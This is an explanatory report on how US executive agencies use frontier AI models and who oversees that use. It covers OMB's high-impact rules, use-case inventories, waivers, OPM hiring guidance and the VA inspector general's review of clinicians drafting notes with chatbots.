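# Oversight of frontier AI use inside US executive agencies

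## How executive agencies are watched and what they now do with frontier models

Executive agencies are the departments and offices that carry out federal law under the President, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the current administration calls the Department of War. Since 2025 they have bought wide access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Oversight of that use falls mostly to people outside the office doing the work: White House budget officials, inspectors general, congressional auditors and committees, judges, members of the public who request records, employees who report wrongdoing, and the companies that supply the models. Most of their powers long predate these models.

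### Scale of use

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, is the largest deployment for which officials have given user figures. The department opened it to service members, civilian staff and contractors in December 2025, at first with Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026).

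The published figures are hard to reconcile. In May 2026 the Pentagon counted over 1.3 million people who had used GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. In June its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", up from 80,000 in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). His figure was probably a running total, because the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) gives about the same number, over 1.6 million, for everyone who used the platform at any point in its first six months. On September 22 a deputy undersecretary, James Mazol, put that total at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million using AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Within two days, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week in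 *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The officials may have been counting different things. It seems safe to conclude that more than half the workforce has tried the platform and that at least several hundred thousand people rely on it. How well it works is harder to judge because, as of June, the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or assessment of quality (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

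Civilian agencies mostly buy through OneGov, a set of government-wide deals that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, negotiates with suppliers. In September 2026, OpenAI said that over 1 million government employees already had access to ChatGPT, and GSA counted about 3.5 million federal employees with access to AI tools (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). The second number exceeds the whole civilian workforce, so it must include military personnel or count some people more than once. Both numbers measure access rather than use.

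The early deals cost each agency a dollar or less, but prices now depend increasingly on use. OpenAI's new agreement halves the price of tokens, the fragments of text that suppliers count to bill for their models, and Anthropic offers 40% off, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Google extended its Gemini deal in November, days after the previous $0.47-per-agency deal expired, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Metered billing shows an agency how much its staff use a model, but not what they ask it.

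The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made ChatGPT available to all its employees in September 2025, the first federal agency to do so, according to CDO Magazine's *HHS Becomes First Federal Agency to Deploy ChatGPT Enterprise for All Employees* (2025). The announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*, urged staff to be "vigilant against barriers that could slow our progress". More than 50,000 people at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) use commercial AI products such as Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Air Force Times reported. Every VA employee can also use VA GPT, a chat tool on the department's own network, according to MeriTalk.

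Another measure is the use-case inventory, a list of AI uses that each civilian agency must compile every year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 entries in the 2025 inventories. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. HHS listed 447, NASA 425 and VA 367. GovExec calculates growth of 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. The figures differ because GovExec starts from 1,757 entries for 2024, while the percentages in the Brookings analysis imply about 2,130. The inventories mix frontier models with much older kinds of AI, and a chatbot with 50,000 users can count as a single entry.

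### What a frontier model adds to older software

A conventional government program does one job. The agency writes down what it wants, buys or builds it, and tests the result against that description. An auditor can start from the same document three years later. Earlier AI mostly fit this pattern, since a model that sorts claims or matches faces has a stated purpose and an output that someone can score.

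The user's prompt determines what a frontier model is used for. An employee can use the same chat window to write a training memo in the morning and summarize an intelligence report in the afternoon, without anyone having to approve a new system. Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to produce reports to Congress (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026). VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that VA staff draft clinical notes with chat tools that were not designed for medicine, and that the department cannot measure how widely they do so.

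This variety makes AI use hard to track with lists. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) concedes that reporting every commercial AI use individually is impracticable. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) therefore lists 20 common uses that an agency may report collectively, including writing first drafts, summarizing long reports, generating code, booking travel and unlocking a phone by facial recognition. An agency must still report a use separately if it counts as high-impact, OMB's category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. Someone has to notice when a particular use meets that definition. The lists also have gaps. FedScoop reported that HHS left out its use of Grok on a public nutrition website.

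Frontier models can also run agents, programs in which the model breaks a task into steps, uses other software to carry them out (searching files, running code, sending messages), reads the results and continues until it finishes or fails. An agent may change a file or send a message before a person looks, whereas a chatbot's answer usually passes through a person before anything happens. A reviewer therefore needs a log of the agent's actions as well as a transcript of the conversation. The Pentagon says its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil by May 2026. HHS has listed one agent, still in development, for answering public-records requests.

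Decisions made with AI are also harder to reconstruct afterwards. An administrator can trace a surprising result from a database query step by step, as Brookings points out, but may be unable to explain or even reproduce the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit. Suppliers often replace their models, so an investigator may find that the version the agency used is no longer running.

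The demand for the tools is easy to understand. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon is "a world of paper", where much of the work goes into rigid forms and talking points. She called wider access to the tools on classified networks "long overdue".

### The overseers and their powers

**The Office of Management and Budget** prepares the President's budget and issues memoranda that bind agencies. It may require civilian agencies to report AI uses at every stage from development to retirement, including AI that a contractor built or that is embedded in other software. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system (a government computer system used for intelligence, military command, weapons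 or classified work). If an agency withholds information, OMB can press it through budget reviews and control over the release of funds, but does not sue. OMB and the agency both answer to the President.

**Inspectors general** are watchdogs inside agencies who report to both the agency head and Congress. The Inspector General Act entitles them to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from contractors. If officials withhold records, an inspector general can report this to the agency head and Congress. The Secretary of Defense may halt an audit or investigation on national security grounds, but Congress must receive notice. Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order them. The VA OIG review made three recommendations, and the department accepted two outright and one "in principle". The President can also dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did with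 more than a dozen in January 2025.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. It has a statutory right to agency records and can sue to enforce that right, except for some material, including records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence. It has sued for access once, in 2002, seeking records of the Vice President's energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case for lack of standing. GAO's findings depend partly on the records agencies already have to keep. When it studied generative AI at 12 agencies in 2025, it compared the inventories of only 11, because the Pentagon is exempt from certain inventory requirements.

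**Congressional committees** can hold hearings and subpoena documents and witnesses from both agencies and companies. Subpoenas generally need the majority party's support, so minority members can often only send letters. If a subpoena is refused, the committee can seek a contempt vote, but criminal contempt cases then go to the Justice Department, itself an executive agency, and civil suits can outlast a Congress. Congress has more power through its control of funding, because it can forbid spending on a purpose or withhold part of a budget until it receives a report. By law, the President must also keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders.

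**Courts** can set aside unlawful agency action, order officials to produce evidence and hold them in contempt. They need a plaintiff who can show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the plaintiff cannot learn what happened. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not sue because they had not shown that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case. The FISA Court, which meets in secret, approves and reviews certain foreign-intelligence surveillance and hears mainly from the government.

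**The Freedom of Information Act** lets anyone request agency records. An agency normally has 20 working days to respond, may withhold material under nine exemptions, and must defend a refusal before a judge if the requester sues. It must search for existing records but need not create an explanation. VA papers that the ACLU (2025) published show what a request can produce. One page is an invitation to a half-hour meeting about Microsoft Copilot in April 2025, with the room number visible and names blacked out for privacy.

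**Whistleblowers** have no power to demand information, but they may know of an AI use that isn't on any list. Federal employees can report evidence of illegality, gross waste or danger to the public to an inspector general, Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation. Intelligence agency staff have separate, narrower protections and must use approved channels for classified material.

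**Suppliers** have no legal authority over agencies and rely on contracts instead. A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model, and the company can refuse a sale, or stop service if the contract allows it. It may see some prompts when the model runs on its own servers, and far fewer when the model runs inside a government network. Its leverage also depends on how easily the customer can switch to another supplier. In May 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, Michael called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

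### Classification and need-to-know

Classification determines which of these people may see the relevant information. Under Executive Order 13526, officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret according to the damage they would expect from its disclosure. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see material at a given level, but to see a particular document the person also needs a "need-to-know", a finding by someone who already holds the information that this person requires it for official work. Special access programs restrict access further, often to people on a named list. Members of Congress and federal judges do not go through clearance investigations, though their staff do. In practice, the agency holding the information usually decides who gets a briefing and how much it contains.

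The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems by sensitivity. GenAI.mil runs at Impact Level 5, for information that is unclassified but not public. Impact Level 6 covers classified data, and Impact Level 7 covers the most sensitive data, including top secret material. Harper reported that Mazol said in September that frontier models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs. An inspector general's cleared auditors may still be able to read the logs on those systems, but a person filing a public-records request will not, and may receive a reply that neither confirms nor denies that any records exist.

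The executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to avoid embarrassment, and OMB applies nearly the same wording to entries that agencies withhold from their public inventories. Outsiders can rarely check whether officials comply. The Justice Department acknowledges that its public inventory is incomplete because of restrictions on sharing information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, and readers cannot tell what is missing.

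### Three questions for each case

The cases in the following sections involve different agencies, tools and laws, but the same questions apply to all of them:

- Can the overseer learn that the use exists?
- Can the overseer understand it?
- Can the overseer change it?

An overseer may learn of a use from as little as a line in an inventory, a briefing or a tip. To understand the use, it needs much more, including the prompts and outputs, the model version, any test results, and some account of what staff did with the answers. To change the use may take a recommendation that the agency accepts, a condition on funding, a court order or a supplier's refusal. An overseer may be able to do one of these things without the others. A supplier may know its model better than anyone in government without knowing what a customer typed into it, and a committee may hear about a program in a closed briefing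 but lack the staff to assess it. Oversight can also lag behind use, because an agency can adopt a chatbot in weeks, while an audit or a lawsuit may take a year or more.

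## The White House budget office's rules for civilian agencies

OMB sets the AI rules for civilian agencies by memorandum. The main one in force is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which OMB director Russell Vought issued on April 3, 2025. It replaced M-24-10, a 2024 Biden administration memorandum, and applies to every executive department and to independent regulators. Most of its safeguards cover only high-impact AI, so which safeguards apply to a use depends largely on how the agency classifies it.

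### Who decides that a use is high-impact

Agencies classify their own uses of AI. Each agency head names a chief AI officer, who sets up a process for deciding which uses are high-impact, keeps a central record of the decisions and may reopen any of them. OMB can ask to see the reasoning, but it does not approve classifications in advance. FedScoop found that most agencies repeated OMB's definition in their own plans and put the chief AI officer in charge of tracking, but that some take many more steps than others to reach a decision.

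The test has two parts. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and the legal or other significant effects must fall on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
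- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

M-25-21 also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing and treating patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals seeking to enter the country, deciding who qualifies for benefits or loans, detecting fraud, and hiring and firing federal employees. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

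The memorandum does not define "principal basis". According to one footnote, AI can be part of a benefits or hiring process without being a principal basis for the result. But a use can be high-impact even when a person makes the final decision. Suppose a caseworker reads a model's summary of a disability file and then denies the claim. The summary may have made little difference if the caseworker also read the file, but it largely determined the decision if the caseworker did not, and the signed decision could look the same in both cases.

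Vought's description of the risks of AI is broader than this test. He says harm can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision, and when the people involved do not know how much the AI influenced them.

### The seven minimum practices

Once a use counts as high-impact, the agency must follow seven practices. Several come with qualifications that leave the agency room for judgment.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for judgment |
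|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the AI against expected real-world results and plan how to reduce its risks | Testers without access to the model may query the service or send the supplier test data |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights | The agency sets the schedule for reassessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Look for harm, security problems and changes in the AI after deployment | Applies "where feasible" |
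| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability that suit the use, with a fail-safe against serious harm | The fail-safe applies "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | Applies "when appropriate"; an existing appeals process will do |
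| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and take account of what they write | Applies "where appropriate" |

The impact assessment is the most demanding requirement. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment and note any gaps, and the official who accepts the risk must see those comments before signing. OMB wants that official to be at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone who answers for the program's results. That person knows the work well but may also be eager to have the tool.

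Frontier models make the testing rule harder to satisfy. An agency that rents a commercial model rarely has the model's code or training data, so it must test the model by sending prompts and examining the answers, or rely on the supplier's tests. It must also repeat the assessment after a significant modification, which could mean every time the supplier releases a version that behaves differently.

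### Deadlines, exemptions and non-compliance

Agencies had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, 180 days to publish a compliance plan and 270 days to write a policy on generative AI. The 24 large agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers also had 90 days to convene a governance board under a deputy secretary or equivalent. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, a year after the memorandum, to document the minimum practices. An agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

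An agency can keep using such a system without following every practice if the use is a pilot or is covered by a waiver. The chief AI officer must certify a pilot, which must be limited in scale and duration, and people who encounter the AI should be able to opt out when possible. M-25-21 sets no maximum number of users or months. A waiver lets an agency skip one or more practices for a particular system. To grant one, the chief AI officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That officer cannot delegate the decision, must renew it every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days, but does not need OMB's approval.

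M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing a deadline. OMB may review agencies periodically or request their records. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so if an agency skipped a test and refused someone a loan, that person could not sue under the memorandum over the skipped test, though other laws might still give them a case.

The rules do not cover AI components of national security systems, and they encourage but do not require intelligence agencies to adopt the minimum practices for high-impact AI. The Pentagon must follow those practices outside its national security systems, but it does not have to inventory individual uses, so the public has no list to check its compliance against.

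### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

The Trump administration kept much of the earlier structure, including chief AI officers, inventories, waivers and most of the safeguards. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) had set minimum practices for two categories of AI, one affecting the public's rights and the other its safety. Its replacement, M-25-21, merged them into a single "high-impact" category. It also dropped separate duties to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, to offer an opt-out where practicable, and to assess effects on equity.

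The current rules also narrow the list of presumed uses. Brookings notes that the earlier rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the current ones cover only AI that serves as a principal basis for it. A tool that shortens a list of suspects for an investigator could easily fall under the earlier rules but not the current ones.

Agencies struggled with the safeguards under the old rules too. OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024), a blog post by the AI auditing company BABL AI. Agencies cited difficulty with independent evaluations and impact assessments, both of which M-25-21 retains in some form.

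### Rules for buying models

On the same day as M-25-21, OMB issued a companion memorandum, M-25-22, on buying AI. It focuses on competition, government data and dependence on one supplier. Agencies should seek contract terms that let them switch suppliers, keep their rights to government data, and prevent a supplier from training its commercial products on that data without express permission. They should also consider requiring suppliers to update their disclosures when they add AI features to a product already under contract. National Law Review notes that both memoranda strongly favor American-made AI.

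M-26-04, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), followed on December 11, 2025. It carries out a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which laid down two principles for the large language models that agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
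- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool. Its developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Every new solicitation or order for a language model must now include terms on compliance with these principles. The agency must request the developer's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a document that typically summarizes training, risks and test scores), user guides, and a channel for complaints about outputs. It may also request other information, such as the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, the kinds of output its filters block, or the results of tests for political bias. Agencies should generally avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The key terms should allow them to end a contract for default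 if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. Where practicable, agencies should add the terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report outputs that break either principle. An auditor could use these reports as a record of wrong or slanted answers from models in daily use, but M-26-04 does not require agencies to count the reports, publish them or send them to OMB. The reporting channel also was not designed for other failures, such as a leak of personal data.

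M-26-04 covers any language model an agency procures, whatever its intended use. An ordinary office chatbot is therefore subject to the neutrality rules even if none of the seven minimum practices applies to it. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director extends it.

Standard contract language has taken longer. GSA proposed an AI clause for its government-wide contracts on March 6, 2026, then left it out of the next contract update and gave companies more time to comment, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

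### What agencies must list

The inventory is the public's main source of information about how agencies use AI. For 2025, agencies had to submit their inventories to OMB by December 22 and publish them by January 28, 2026. OMB had planned an earlier date but postponed it because of the 43-day government shutdown.

Agencies must list most AI uses individually. Each entry gives the purpose, supplier, stage of development and type of output, and whether the system handles personal information. For the common office uses described earlier, an agency need only certify that it has them. The military and intelligence uses already mentioned are exempt, as is most basic and applied research.

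For a deployed high-impact use, the form has nine more fields, most of them multiple-choice, that roughly follow the minimum practices. An agency can report that it tested a system without giving the result, and the form has no field for the number of users or the model version. An agency may withhold an entry from the public where the law allows, but if it has waived a safeguard for a withheld use, OMB still requires it to publish the number of waived requirements.

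### The numbers

GovExec reported that agencies marked 445 of the 3,611 AI uses in their 2025 inventories as high-impact, and that the Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of those. The number of high-impact uses rose from 351 in 2024, but their share of the total fell from 16.5% to 12.3%.

Part of the fall in the high-impact share comes from a change in what NASA reports. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 because it began to include research projects, and only one of them is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

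Agencies listed 110 uses that M-25-21 presumes are high-impact but that officials decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 175 kept a high-impact label, 32 lost it and eight gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including tools that help FBI field offices sort threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Most high-impact uses kept the label when the rules changed, but those that lost it include some where a mistake could put someone under investigation or cause agents to miss a threat.

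Information about safeguards was also incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least one required detail about risk. Agencies that left fields blank may still have done the work, and some filled in their answers that same month.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs completed all nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. It also reports that the Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. These are the best signs that the deadline changed what agencies did.

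NASA said its one high-impact AI use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete and monitoring rules were still in progress. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. When FedScoop published its report, the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither posted updated inventories nor answered its questions.

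Some agencies reclassified their systems instead. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management system was no longer high-impact. The Energy Department did the same for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which exempted them from the minimum practices. Either decision may have been correct, since a general office assistant is not obviously the basis for decisions about anyone's benefits or safety. But the timing meant that the agencies reclassified these systems rather than bringing them into compliance.

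Waivers remain rare. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for past lessons. The department lists that tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. The small number of waivers is not very reassuring, because an agency that can reclassify a use has little reason to seek a waiver. A waiver needs annual renewal and covers only the practices it names, whereas a finding that a use is not high-impact exempts it from all seven.

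### How the category can narrow: federal hiring

Hiring is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. But on August 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that many uses of AI in hiring do not meet the definition of high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) lists four kinds of use that are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analyzing past hiring in aggregate.

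To support the evaluation of applicants, a model may screen résumés, summarize candidates and propose which ones fail the minimum qualifications. It may also score and rank them if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the evidence and adopts the result, that review, not the AI's output, justifies the decision. Kupor adds that human oversight does not exempt a use by itself. If officials simply ratify the model's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

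That condition is in some tension with the tool's purpose, because an official who reads every application in full saves only limited time by using a summary. Officials would save more time by reading less, but the summary would then become a principal basis for the decision. To find out whether officials were still reading applications in full, an auditor would need to compare a sample of applications, AI outputs and officials' notes. OPM requires agencies to keep each hiring action documented and auditable, and it plans to include AI-assisted steps in its own oversight of agency hiring. It also supplies sample wording for a finding that a use is not high-impact.

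OPM regards agencies' earlier caution as the bigger problem. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM wrote that agencies had been reading the high-impact standard too broadly, and that hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed OPM's clearer instructions but worried that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job "and still that tool is not subject to these minimum risk management practices".

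The OPM memo is advisory, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. But OPM consulted OMB when writing the memo, and an agency that follows it can cite it to defend its decisions.

### Speed and self-assessment

The administration argues that slow rules also do harm. When the White House (2025) announced M-25-21 and M-25-22, federal technology official Greg Barbaccia blamed a widening gap in AI adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has similarly complained that purchasing and security reviews often leave agencies with outdated technology. The Federation of American Scientists offers some outside support, finding that the layers of AI guidance on top of ordinary purchasing rules can be hard for agencies and suppliers to navigate. Faster adoption may also bring real benefits. A State Department official estimates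 that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week.

It is much less clear that the 2024 safeguards held agencies back. Judging by Brookings' figures, reported uses roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, although M-24-10 was in force for most of 2024, and then rose more slowly in 2025. Better reporting explains some of the growth in both periods, and the counts do not show how many projects agencies abandoned. But Brookings also found many other obstacles that relaxing the definition of high-impact AI would not remove, including a shortage of technical staff, cautious managers and inflexible budgets.

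The critics mostly want agencies to use AI with safeguards, but they object that the same agency chooses the tool, classifies it, tests it, reviews the test and decides whether to waive the rules. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the principal-basis test "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested asking instead whether AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to determine. That test would be simpler to audit, but it would also cover many trivial uses, all of which agencies already short of reviewers would have to assess. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FEDagent that the Justice Department's descriptions make it extremely difficult to tell who is doing the oversight or testing.

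The Small Business Administration classifies its own AI uses and identified none as high-impact in its 2025 inventory, although it backs loans, an activity on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, a generative AI strategy and a governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The board had been due by July 2025, more than a year earlier.

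### Rules for agents

By early July 2026, OMB had issued no memorandum specifically on AI agents. The last memorandum on the White House list at that time was M-26-15, on cryptography. M-26-14, issued in May, covers the logs that agencies keep to detect cyberattacks, which may help investigators reconstruct what an AI agent did. Also in May, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and foreign partners published a guide to the security risks of AI agents, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026).

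M-25-21 covers fully autonomous systems, so an agent that took a high-impact action would need human oversight suited to that use. But agencies do not have to have a person approve every step. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm and cannot practically wait for human approval.

Staffing may push agencies further in that direction. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported in October that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said the government no longer had the resources to keep a person in the loop and would have to let AI tools "do the work, and then report back to us". He would give agents minimal privileges and monitor the network continuously. Those measures might contain a security failure, but network monitoring would not show a caseworker that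 an agent had misread a farmer's application. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection said at the same event that they still wanted humans in the loop.

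## Veterans Affairs chatbots and the inspector general

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs its hospitals and clinics through the Veterans Health Administration (VHA). VA labels more of its AI uses as high-impact than any other agency, but in 2026 its inspector general reported that clinicians were writing patient notes with two chatbots that had gone through none of OMB's safeguards.

### How the inspectors worked

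The review began on October 14, 2025, and paused from October 20 to November 12 because of the government shutdown. Inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders of VHA and the department's technology office. They did not report examining chat transcripts or patient charts, or testing the chatbots' accuracy. The review can therefore show which safeguards were missing, but not how often the chatbots made errors.

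On January 15, 2026, before finishing their full report, the inspectors published a short warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, they told VHA's leaders that they had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. Interviews continued until February 2, VHA replied to a draft of the full report on May 19, and the final version came out on June 11.

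The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat, one of the two chatbots. VA OIG disclosed that the team ran interview transcripts and other evidence through it with standardized, peer-reviewed prompts, then checked the output against the originals. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) drew wider attention to the practice in September. VA OIG said this was not a high-impact use because its healthcare inspectors do not rely on AI as the principal basis for decisions. VA makes a similar claim about its clinicians, but they had no vetted prompts.

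### What clinicians did with the chatbots

VA built VA GPT, and Microsoft supplies Copilot Chat. The department authorized both chatbots for use with patient information. A clinician pastes in material, such as a visit transcript, tells the chatbot what to do with it, and can then copy the draft into the patient's health record. Neither tool could search the web at the time of the review, so their medical information was out of date. VHA has since said that web search works in Copilot Chat.

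Because VA could not measure clinical use, the inspectors looked for indirect signs. An internal forum about VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days, and a more general AI forum had 4,835. Those figures show interest in AI, but they don't distinguish clinical from administrative staff.

Better evidence came from an app that two VHA employees had built for sharing prompts. It held 135 prompts, of which the inspectors judged 79 to be clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing notes, 17 for summarizing and six for other purposes. The prompts show that staff were using the chatbots for patient care and sharing their methods with colleagues. Because employees chose what to upload, the 59% clinical share cannot be generalized to all VA prompts. VA offered tips on writing prompts but did not centrally check the prompts or their outputs.

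The inspectors cited an outside study in which AI-written clinical notes had a hallucination (fabrication) rate of 1.5%. The researchers rated 44% of those fabrications as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences containing relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. The study did not test VA's chatbots, whose error rates could be higher or lower. The wording of a prompt can also affect how many errors a model makes.

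Once a clinician pastes a draft into a record, nothing marks it as AI-written. If a model turned out to omit drug allergies from its summaries, VA could not find the affected notes and correct them.

VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. That is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and staff may report what happened to the patient without recording that a chatbot was involved. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety called tracing AI's role in an incident "very tricky." The center had asked for an AI category in 2025 but had not received a decision. The officials who rolled out the chatbots had not coordinated with the center, and its AI lead recalled only one meeting on AI with VHA's digital health office.

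### Why a rule about intended use missed the chatbots

VA did classify a similar product, its Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact under OMB's test, so the minimum practices apply to it. The scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the medical note. Most of the clinical prompts in the sharing app had a chatbot do a similar job.

An official could compare the scribe's single purpose with OMB's definition before anyone used the tool. But VA GPT and Copilot Chat were general office assistants when officials classified them, and it was only later that employees, who do not fill in inventories, put them to clinical use through individual prompts. These uses are also easy to mistake for the common office work that agencies may report collectively, since 73 of the 79 clinical prompts were for notes or summaries.

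OMB's presumption that AI used in diagnosing or treating patients is high-impact could have served as a safeguard. The 2025 inventory form lets agencies mark uses they have exempted from a presumption, but VA marked none of its entries this way, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. VA apparently never formally argued that writing clinical notes with a chatbot falls outside the presumption. It had classified the product without considering that particular use.

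The department's classification has some logic. Most of what people type into an office chatbot has nothing to do with medicine, and testing the whole product as a medical tool would burden a lot of harmless work. A drafted note may also only record a decision the doctor has already made, but a different doctor may rely on it months later without knowing how it was produced. It would make more sense to attach the safeguards to the task, so that nobody may use any chatbot for clinical notes until VA has tested it for that purpose. VA would then need a way to tell when staff were using chatbots for clinical notes, which it did not have.

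### The search-engine defense

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and that users were responsible. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair reading of the memorandum in which OMB tells agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation. After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care.

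The inspectors called the comparison with search engines flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chatbot writes new text. A doctor who follows a search result can see who wrote the page, but a note drafted by a chatbot may mix what the patient said with what the model added. Omissions are even harder to spot for a busy doctor, who has to remember what should be there.

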